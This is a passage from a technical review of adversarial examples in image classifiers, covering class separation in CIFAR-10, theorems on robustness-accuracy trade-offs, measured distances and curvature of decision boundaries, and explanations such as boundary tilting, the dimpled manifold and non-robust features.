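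Later measurements on other datasets are less clear. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a smallest gap of 0.345 for STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and 0.067 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The second figure is barely above 2ε. But the paper also gives a smallest ℓ2 distance of 0 for CIFAR-100. Two images at distance 0 in one norm are identical in every norm, so the 0.067 figure can be correct only if it excludes those pairs. *OCCAM* (2024) reports three duplicates with conflicting labels among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images, eight among 40,000 images from the thousand-class ImageNet, and none in CIFAR-10. Such conflicts are rare enough to reduce a classifier's accuracy very little. However, the counts cover only exact copies, so they do not establish how wide the gaps in ImageNet are.

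### A robust classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues prove that r-separated classes always admit a classifier that is accurate and robust to changes of size r. For each class i, let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, and define a score

fᵢ(x) = dᵢ(x) / r

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. The proof has three steps.

1. Take an example x of class y. Its distance to its own class is 0, so its score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2.
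2. Move x by at most r. By the triangle inequality, the distance to a class changes by no more than the length of the move, so no score changes by more than 1.
3. The score for y is now at most 1 and every other score is at least 1, so the classifier still picks y. A tie can occur only after a move of exactly r.

Step 2 is that the scores have a local Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, meaning they change by at most 1/r per unit of distance near an example. The argument holds in any norm and any number of dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27 of the 255 steps per colour value. This is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

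To test whether an ordinary neural network can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues included the test images in training. The CIFAR-10 network classified 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack. Fitting this benchmark's images and labels therefore does not require a decision boundary within ε of the data.

Other studies reach the same conclusion by calculating the lowest robust error that any classifier could have. They use optimal transport to find the best way to pair inputs of opposite classes that an attacker could make identical. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that are lower than the robust error of the best defences. According to Yang and colleagues, the estimates are zero at typical limits on perturbation size.

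### What the gaps leave open

The classifier in the proof needs the distance from x to every possible member of a class, which nobody has. The obvious substitute, the distance to the nearest training image, turns the classifier into the nearest-neighbour rule. Park and colleagues found that this rule correctly labels only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 test images using ℓ∞ distance and 35.46% using ℓ2, compared with 10% for guessing.

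They conclude that pixel space itself imposes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and that classes must be compact as well as separate. They require the widest distance within a class to be smaller than the gap between classes. This condition guarantees that the nearest-neighbour rule succeeds, but other classifiers do not need it, since ordinary networks reach about 95% accuracy on the same pixels. The poor nearest-neighbour result is evidence that separation gives little help in learning, but it does not contradict the existence proof.

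A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave the images random labels and measured the gaps again. For CIFAR-10, the smallest gap between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still four times ε. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. So the theorem also gives a robust classifier for randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, although no method could predict random labels for new ones. Much of the measured gap seems to arise because any two photographs differ a lot in at least one colour value, and ℓ∞ counts only the largest difference.

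A better reason to expect separation beyond the sample is that the usual budgets are meant to be too small to change an image's true label. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) points out that this amounts to assuming separated classes. If two images of different classes lay within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. This argument depends on a judgement about what images show, which a finite sample can neither prove nor replace.

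Even a wide gap between classes is a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10, the training radius that gave the best overall accuracy was less than a fifth of the radius that class separation would allow. When Yang and colleagues withheld the test images, the method behind their near-perfect network classified only 41.75% of them correctly under attack.

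### A problem in which robustness costs accuracy

Some researchers had argued that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy on certain tasks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a two-class problem in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attack.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, say 3/√d. One weak feature barely helps predict the label. But the average of all d has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so it has the same sign as y about 99.9% of the time.

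An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. Their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature withstands any change smaller than 1, but a classifier that uses it alone is right only 95% of the time.

The conflict extends to every possible classifier. Let a be a classifier's error rate on inputs whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its natural error is 0.95a + 0.05b. After the attack, an input with the right strong feature looks exactly like an input from the opposite class with the wrong one. The classifier gets it right only if it would have been mistaken about a genuine input of that kind, which happens with probability b. By the same reasoning, it gets the remaining attacked inputs right with probability a. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

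0.95b + 0.05a

For a natural error of δ, this is largest when a = 0 and b = δ/0.05, where it equals 19δ. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and more training data cannot raise that limit.

People appear to classify images both accurately and robustly, which suggests that image classification is unlike this problem. Tsipras and colleagues respond that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore.

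Yang and colleagues reply that the constructed classes are not r-separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussian distributions are unbounded. They add that the bound applies only when ε is at least 2η, whereas the usual perturbation budgets are far smaller than the gaps between images. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

A sample from the constructed problem would pass the same test, which weakens this reply. With 3,072 weak features, η is about 0.054 and ε about 0.108. Among 50,000 samples, the closest two with different labels would be roughly 3.8 apart, or 35 times ε, because with thousands of independent features at least one nearly always differs greatly. The classes would therefore appear well separated, yet no classifier could combine 99% accuracy on new inputs with a robust accuracy above 19%. The measurements on a fixed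 set of benchmark images rule out a forced trade-off only for those images. For new images, the case against a forced trade-off has to rest on human vision and on the judgement that small changes don't change the true label.

### Are the classifiers too simple?

Nakkiran (2019) accepts in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to be examples. He suggests that the models in use may be too simple to match them.

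In the first of two constructions, an input has n values, each equal to the label y with probability 0.51 and to −y with probability 0.49. The sign of their sum is a majority vote, and its error falls exponentially as n grows. The sum lies about 0.02n on the correct side of zero, and an attacker with ε = 1/2 can shift it by 0.5n, so the vote fails. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above some fixed level, however large n is. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classifying removes the perturbation, so the robust error equals the tiny natural error.

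Linear classifiers that add up some chosen subset of the values obey a trade-off:

robust error + (natural error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive constant γ. As the natural error approaches 0, the robust error approaches 1. The problem itself imposes no such trade-off, as the rounding classifier proves. Any two different inputs are 2 apart in ℓ∞, so the gaps are wide, but a linear classifier cannot exploit them.

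Rounding is a simple remedy, but it doesn't work in Nakkiran's second construction. There, the input is a string of random bits plus one small extra value that encodes the label. The label is a function of the bits that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier uses the extra value and is always right. An attacker can erase that value, and the classifier must then compute the label from the bits. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but it would take too long to run on long strings. Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests an easier one that networks of a given size still can't compute.

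Some evidence from networks fits this explanation. Mądry and colleagues found that under adversarial training, small networks sometimes learned to give every input the same answer. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three small networks on a constructed two-class problem and found that their boundaries were simpler than robustness required, while the nearest-neighbour rule was much more robust. The CIFAR-10 network that had seen the test images is evidence against the explanation. A standard architecture evidently has enough capacity to represent a robust boundary around tens of thousands of known images, though a boundary that also works for new images might need more.

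A shortage of data could produce the same symptoms even when the model class is adequate. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies problems where some linear classifier has zero robust error at radius r. Learning a robust linear classifier can still require a number of examples proportional to the dimension, while learning one that is only accurate in the ordinary sense takes far fewer.

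### How far the best robust boundary moves

A theorem from October 2026 removes all limits on the classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two regions of input space. One is the region where the positive label is more likely, which is where the best ordinary classifier answers "positive". The other is the positive region of a classifier with the lowest possible robust error at budget ε. They measure the mismatch by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

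- C√ε if the ordinary boundary may have corners
- Cε if the ordinary boundary is smooth

where C does not depend on ε. An earlier result by Morris and Murray had a bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.031, that power is 0.999, so the bound was useless for images.

A two-dimensional corner shows where the square root comes from. Robust error includes the inputs within ε of the boundary, so each unit of boundary length adds roughly ε to it. Rounding off a corner to a depth s shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to s, which reduces the error by about εs. But it also mislabels a tip with an area of about s², where one label is more likely than the other by a margin of about s, so it adds about s³ to the error. The two effects balance when s is about √ε. On a smooth curve, shifting the boundary by s also removes about εs of error but adds about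 s², so the effects balance when s is about ε.

The theorem assumes that the two classes have continuous densities that change at a limited rate near the ordinary boundary. It also assumes that inputs occur in every region, and that the difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The result holds for any norm, but the definition of smooth depends on the norm. In the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the dimension.

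These assumptions describe the situation that r-separation excludes, in which inputs occur right up to the boundary and both labels are equally likely there. Some boundary error is therefore unavoidable. The theorem limits how far robustness moves the boundary but does not guarantee a low robust error. It is also compatible with the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong feature in that problem takes only two values, so the inputs lack the continuous density that the theorem assumes. Morris and colleagues describe the Tsipras result as being about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers.

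A shift of order ε reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on C, and a pair of Gaussian classes shows that the reduction can be large. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the exact solution for classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the best weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attacker's budget. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two weight vectors point in the same direction, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

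Now suppose the data has two independent features, one with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second feature is small but reliable, so the ordinary classifier gives it a large weight. At a budget of 0.2, Kumano's formula gives the following accuracies.

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 98.7% | 9.0% |
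| Best robust | 85.5% | 79.6% |

At a budget of 0.02, the best robust classifier loses only about 0.03 percentage points of natural accuracy. This loss goes to zero as ε shrinks, as the theorem of Morris and colleagues implies, but it is severe once the attacker can reverse the faint feature.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, on a bounded region where both classes have densities above some positive minimum. In d dimensions, it requires roughly ε^(−1.5d) examples if the boundary may have corners, and slightly more than ε^(−2d) if it is smooth. For ε = 0.031 and only ten dimensions, the smaller of these is about 4 × 10²². They suspect that fewer would do, but expect to need enough examples to fill every ball of radius ε, or around 10¹⁵ in ten dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions.

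## Measured distances from images to trained networks' boundaries

Researchers can search directly for the boundaries of existing networks, which proofs about all possible classifiers don't locate. They can easily find some point on a boundary by taking two images that the network labels differently and repeatedly halving the line segment between them, each time keeping the half whose ends have different labels. Finding the boundary point closest to a given image is much harder, because the boundary is curved and a search can settle on a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest of all.

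### Searching for the closest point

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) used optimisation to search for the "flip point" closest to an image. A flip point is an input at which the network gives two classes equal probability and no other class a higher one. To keep the search manageable, they trained a network on only two CIFAR-10 classes, ships and planes, and reduced each image to 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise its coarse and fine patterns. The network labelled 84.05% of test images correctly. Several optimisation programs almost always found the same flip point, which suggests, but does not prove, that it was the closest.

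The distances varied widely. One image was 0.178 from its flip point in ℓ2, and another was 2.14 away. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also pushed the first image as far towards the wrong label as a budget of 0.5 allowed. The result was 0.494 from the original image, almost three times as far as necessary, because this type of attack is not designed to find the nearest point on the boundary. It would have failed on the second image, whose flip point was outside the budget.

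For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the difference between the two class scores divided by the length of that difference's gradient. In this network, the same formula underestimated distances below 0.01 by a factor of about two, and some larger ones by a factor of 20 or more. Following the gradient's direction until the label changed worked much better, giving on average 1.06 times the distance to the flip point. For 7% of the images, though, that line left the range of valid images before it met a boundary.

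### Fifty directions around each image

The closest point shows how far the boundary is from an image in only one direction. Paiton and colleagues measured whether the boundary is also close in other directions, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16.

1. Search for the shortest change δ that makes the network mislabel the image, by minimising 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂. Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, so the first term rewards a confident mistake and the second a short change. The program tunes the weight κ as it goes.
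2. Search again, now requiring the change to be at right angles to every change found so far.
3. Stop after 50 changes.

The first n changes span an n-dimensional subspace in which the boundary is unusually close. Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions within each subspace and found the boundary along each one by repeatedly halving the search interval.

The search keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 from the start. Earlier studies had chosen perpendicular directions first and then clipped pixel values to this range, which changes the angles between the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated two such methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

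The search found 50 directions for each of the 100 images, so the boundary must bend around the images unless the search often missed the closest point by a wide margin. If the boundary were a single plane, an exact search would find only one direction, because every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to the plane. If it were nine planes, one for each wrong class, an exact search would find at most nine.

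### The distances

Paiton and colleagues report accuracy at various lengths of change. Each figure equals the network's natural accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images whose boundary is farther away than that length, so dividing by the natural accuracy gives the number of those images. For the smaller design, the table shows how many images have a boundary within each ℓ2 distance along the first and tenth directions.

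| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Nearly half of the images are within 0.1 of the ordinary network's boundary. A change of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, alters each value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. From every image, the boundary is within 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget, in at least ten perpendicular directions.

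Adversarial training raised the median distance from a little over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. Even with a training budget of 0.5, 28 of the 100 images remained within that distance of the boundary. According to the paper's abstract, distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but they increase in its text and tables.

All of these distances are upper bounds, which strengthens the conclusion for the ordinary network. The small sample is not a serious problem either. If more than 3% of the images that the network classifies correctly were over 0.5 from the boundary, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one. The sample was not quite random, because it included only images that both networks classified correctly, but this probably favoured easy images that lie farther from the boundary.

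The comparison between the two networks is less certain, because it depends on the search working about equally well on both. Paiton and colleagues report that their average shortest distances agree with those from earlier attacks, but all of these searches could have missed a closer point, and only lower bounds on the distance could rule that out.

The length at which a person notices a change depends on the change's direction. For the adversarially trained network, a change of length 1.12 made one ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse was still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2. The changes generally became noticeable at around the 20th direction for this network and beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

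The larger design gave similar results. The two ordinary networks had nearly the same distances. Among the adversarially trained networks, the larger one had its boundary farther out, but this difference was much smaller than that between ordinary and adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy does. But both designs are residual networks, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of architectures.

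The same measurements on 500 MNIST digits gave much larger distances. For an ordinary network, 98% of the digits were within a distance of 2 from the boundary, compared with 30% for an adversarially trained one. Retraining each network from five random starting points changed the distances less than choosing a different image did.

### Isolated pockets or a continuous surface

Szegedy and co-authors suggested early on that adversarial examples occupy small, isolated pockets scattered through the input space. Yu and co-authors proposed in 2019 that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them. If either were right, a direction halfway between two adversarial directions should usually miss the nearby errors, and the distance to the boundary along it should be much larger.

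Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary only occasionally extended much farther out between two axes. The distance to the boundary in directions between the axes grew smoothly as they added dimensions, mostly over the first few. In one image's 50-dimensional subspace, the average distance along random directions was 0.093. They take these results as evidence against both pockets and spikes, and for the view that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions.

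Paiton and colleagues excluded sampled directions that met the boundary only outside the valid pixel range. In some subspaces this removed up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. Distant crossings are more likely than near ones to fall outside the range, so the reported distances are probably too short on average. The problem is worse on MNIST, where 90% of the ordinary network's crossings in six-dimensional subspaces were out of range.

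Fifty dimensions are also less than 2% of the 3,072, and the search picked them because the boundary was close in those directions. It is far away in most others. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified test ships, and 89% of the lines never left the region that their network labelled "ship". Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, found that networks remain vulnerable when an attacker can change only a share of the input dimensions, but that attacks get harder as that share shrinks. Adversarial examples can therefore be so rare that random noise hardly ever produces one, even if they are not isolated from each other.

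A different measurement starts from the regions on the far side of the boundary. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% probability. They began with images of pure noise and followed the gradient until each one passed that threshold for, say, "cat". They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread over, using

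(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the images along their D main directions of variation. The result is D if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while for real images of a class it was about 10.

Salvatore and colleagues infer that each class region fills so much of the space that any image must be close to it. Across the 18 networks they compared, images were farther from class regions with fewer dimensions, and networks with these lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

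The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears. The starting noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so if each image needs to move only a short way to become a "cat", the collection will still vary in nearly all of them. The high count may therefore reflect the region's nearness rather than explain it. The idealised calculation also leaves most of the nearness unexplained. It treats a class region as a randomly placed ellipsoid, and as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, the typical distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7. Paiton and colleagues often measured boundaries only 0.1 away from real images.

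### How the boundary bends

A surface in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point, which measure how sharply it bends along n − 1 perpendicular directions. They are all 0 for a plane and all 1/r for a sphere of radius r. Paiton and colleagues calculated these curvatures for 50 of the images, at the boundary points along the first ten directions. The calculation uses second derivatives, so they trained new versions of the smaller network with a smoother activation function. The change had little effect on accuracy.

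They checked their formula on spheres, where the right answer is known, and found that two earlier formulas failed. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, Moosavi-Dezfooli's formula was off by 150 on average, and the formula by Poole and co-authors was off by 0.1. The second error is minor, because a single false zero among ten values would produce exactly it, and one false zero among 3,072 values would hardly matter.

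At every boundary point Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved near adversarial examples than midway between test images, and more curved within the subspaces of close directions than within random ones. This agrees with Fawzi (2018), which found that the boundary near images is flat in most directions and that networks are most vulnerable in the few directions where it curves. Adversarial training flattened the boundary near adversarial examples and between test images, though less so in random subspaces. For the larger design, Paiton and colleagues had to limit the calculation to ten images and eight directions, but they found much the same pattern.

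Adversarial training also changed which classes lay on the other side of the boundary. In the smaller network, eight of the ten classes (all but bird and ship) had a more even mix of neighbours afterwards. This finding is less robust than the others, since only six classes changed this way in the larger network.

### How much boundary lies near the data

A decision boundary that passes close to an image may be smooth there or folded many times. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) tried to measure how folded the boundary is by estimating its surface area around the training images.

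They sampled 100,000 random points within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the training images, usually 0.2, and counted how many lay within a much smaller distance ε of the boundary. The volume of a thin layer around a surface is about the surface's area times the layer's thickness, so for small ε the share of points this close to the boundary is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. They repeated the measurement around boundary points on lines between training images of different classes.

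The experiments used networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Among convolutional networks, which suit images, test accuracy was highest at or near the dropout rate that gave the smallest boundary area around the training images. Fully connected networks did not show this pattern consistently.

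For speed, Burfitt and colleagues tested each point with a single gradient step in ℓ∞ and counted it only if that step changed the label. Their estimates are therefore lower bounds on the volume, and differences between networks could partly reflect how well one step works on each. The formula relating volume to area is for ℓ2, so they also needed a theorem about switching norms. The theorem gives a ratio of about 0.8 between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances from a random plane, which is impossible because the ℓ2 length of a change is never less than its largest entry. The formulas for linear classifiers give a ratio of about 44 in 3,072 dimensions. The error has little effect on the argument, which needs only a nearly constant ratio.

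The sampled points are also noisy copies of the images rather than the images themselves. With a radius of 0.2, they differ from the originals by up to 51 of the 255 steps per colour value. The method can therefore compare how much boundary different networks have near the data, but it does not measure how far the images are from the boundary.

### The boundary during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked how the distance from images to the boundary changed during training. After every pass through the training data, they estimated the average distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. They used DeepFool, an attack that approximates the boundary by planes, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.

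Before training, images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first pass through the training data and then declined, steeply at first and more slowly later, while accuracy rose. The distance kept falling even when accuracy had almost stopped improving, and it was about the same for training and test images. This conflicts with the common view that training pushes the boundary away from the data.

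When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the distance to the boundary stayed much higher than with ordinary training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average ℓ2 distance ended up nearly twice as large. The training attack was limited in ℓ∞, so the benefit carried over to a different norm.

With both kinds of training, the images that a network got wrong were much closer to the boundary than those it got right. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards the misclassified images. Once the boundary passes one of these images, the image is classified correctly but is still very close to it. They add that this cannot account for the whole decline in distance, because the boundary also moved closer to correctly classified images in general.

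The distances are again upper bounds, and DeepFool may overestimate them by more on some networks than on others. The detailed results are for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The paper also mentions CIFAR-10 experiments, but it describes itself as work in progress and leaves those results for a later version.

Mickisch and colleagues considered and rejected two explanations for the decline in distance. They ruled out overfitting because the distance was already falling while test error was still improving, and a lack of capacity because the same architectures could keep the boundary farther away under adversarial training. The capacity argument works only if the adversarially trained networks are also accurate, since a network that is too small might achieve accuracy or distance but not both. The MNIST networks meet this condition, because their error was close to the best achievable with both kinds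 of training. So, at least on simple digits, these networks could classify accurately with a more distant boundary, and Mickisch and colleagues could not explain why ordinary training brought it closer.

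## Why training leaves the boundary close to the data

In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are far apart, and a robust boundary exists for the known images. But ordinary training puts the boundary within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25 of almost every image. Researchers disagree about whether the data, the training method or both cause this, though some of their explanations describe nearly the same geometry.

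### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, start from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images barely vary until it runs almost parallel to the data. The boundary is then very close to the images, but the classifier still gives almost all of them the same labels as before the tilt.

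Suppose each input has two values, u and v. The value u is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while v is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 for both classes. A classifier that uses the sign of u has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the input (1, 0).

Now consider a classifier that uses the sign of u + 10v. It mislabels an input with u = 1 only if v is below −0.1, which is ten standard deviations from the mean, so in practice it makes no errors either. But its boundary is much closer to (1, 0), at a distance of

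1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.0995

The nearest boundary point is about (0.99, −0.099). An attacker who moves the input there hardly changes u but gives v a value that no real input has. With u + 30v, the boundary is 0.033 away, but the classifier still mislabels only about one input in 2,300.

Tanay and Griffin give a general formula for Gaussian data. If the boundary's tilt increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of inputs that change label is

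[arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)] / π

where r is the standard deviation in the thin direction divided by that in the wide one. For r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels, while a typical input ends up about six times closer to the boundary.

This shows that tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They tested this explanation with support vector machines, linear classifiers trained with an adjustable penalty for fitting the training data too closely. In one test, the images had a noisy left half and a right half that was black for one class and white for the other, and 5% of the images were pure noise. With a suitable penalty, the classifier's weights pointed within 3° of the line joining the two class averages. Without the penalty, the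 classifier fitted every noise image, the angle rose to 87°, and the changes that fooled it were barely visible.

The same pattern appeared in classifiers trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Weakening the penalty increased the angle from 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty strength.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but one of their results weakens this suggestion. When they rescaled each pixel before training and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy, test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, yet the tilt angle was about 86°. Strong tilting can therefore occur without overfitting. Mickisch and colleagues also found that the boundary moved closer to images while test error was still falling.

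### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give another reason for the boundary to run almost parallel to the data. Natural images lie on or near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for images on that surface, so the boundary can run anywhere off the surface without increasing the loss.

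Imagine the images as points on a flat sheet of paper in the middle of a room, with patches of cats and patches of dogs. One might expect the boundary to consist of vertical walls between the patches. Shamir and colleagues predict a nearly horizontal boundary instead, which dips just under the cats and rises just over the dogs. They argue that training produces it in two phases:

1. **Clinging.** Suppose the boundary starts well above the paper and the network labels everything below it "dog". The cats are then wrong, and training on them pulls the boundary down. The dogs are already right and have little effect. The boundary quickly gets close to the paper.
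2. **Dimpling.** The boundary then bends slightly to put each image on the correct side. If the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow bends are enough. But a steep score also means that a small vertical step changes the label.

If this is right, the distance from images to the boundary should fall early in training and then level off. Shamir and colleagues observed this in a CIFAR-10 network, but Mickisch and colleagues found that the distance kept falling on simpler images, so the evidence for two phases is mixed.

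The model also predicts that the shortest route to the boundary is nearly perpendicular to the surface. To test this, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They found that attacks restricted to moving along the surface needed much larger changes than ordinary PGD attacks.

However, an attack restricted to any small set of directions needs a larger perturbation to cross the boundary. For a flat boundary and k random directions out of n, the perturbation must be about √(n/k) times as large. The table compares this factor with the measured one.

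| Dataset | Surface dimensions | Image dimensions | Measured factor | Factor for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Only the CIFAR-10 result supports the prediction. On the other two datasets, moving along the surface was easier for the attacker than moving in random directions would have been. The approximation of the surface was also rough, since the average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from its rebuilt version, about 26 times its distance to the boundary.

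Tilting and dimples both explain adversarial examples that leave the surface of natural images. Salvatore and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete, because Stutz and co-authors also found adversarial examples on the surface. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz and co-authors consider these ordinary generalisation errors, which would need a separate explanation.

In the CIFAR-10 test, attacks along the surface needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.87, nearly four times the usual budget of 0.5. The changes were also meaningful to a person, such as reshaping a plane's wings to look like a bird's. The finding by Stutz and co-authors therefore limits what the dimpled manifold model can explain but does not contradict its account of the closest adversarial examples.

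### Predictive but fragile features

In the tilting example, the thin direction v contained no information about the class. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks rely on thin directions because they help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where y is the label (+1 or −1), and fragile, or "non-robust" in their terms, if an attacker's small changes to the input can remove or reverse that correlation.

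The Gaussian example that illustrated Kumano's formula has a small but reliable feature of this kind. The best ordinary classifier for that example is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 from the average input of each class. The classifier is not overfitted, because no other classifier would be more accurate on new inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features:

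1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a random target class and made a tiny change that caused the network to predict it.
3. They labelled the changed image with the target class, so a picture that was plainly a dog might have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

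The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%.

In a harder version, the original class determined the target class, so every dog image might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then call test dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new networks still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 64.4% of Restricted ImageNet images correctly, so the tiny changes must contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples merely reflect one network's overfitting.

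Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good robust accuracy, which suggests that robustness depends on the data as well as the training method.

The mislabelled-image result has some limits. Goh found that in the random-target version, a network could get a little accuracy from robust features that the attack had slightly altered. The harder version avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong class. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images, so fragile features cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. *Adversarial Examples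 Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes the stricter standard that a network should also be able to learn good general representations from fragile features alone if they are as useful as natural ones.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the same experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary is a distance ε below each cat and ε above each dog. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each dog up by 2ε, and the second network is trained on these shifted images with their labels swapped. If its boundary first follows the shifted images and then bends by ε to fit the new labels, it ends up close to the first network's boundary, with the original images on the correct side.

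The explanation depends on the boundary following the shifted surface. Shamir and colleagues illustrate this with a schematic drawing but do not measure it in this experiment. A flat boundary at the original height would also separate the shifted images perfectly, while giving no useful labels to the unshifted ones.

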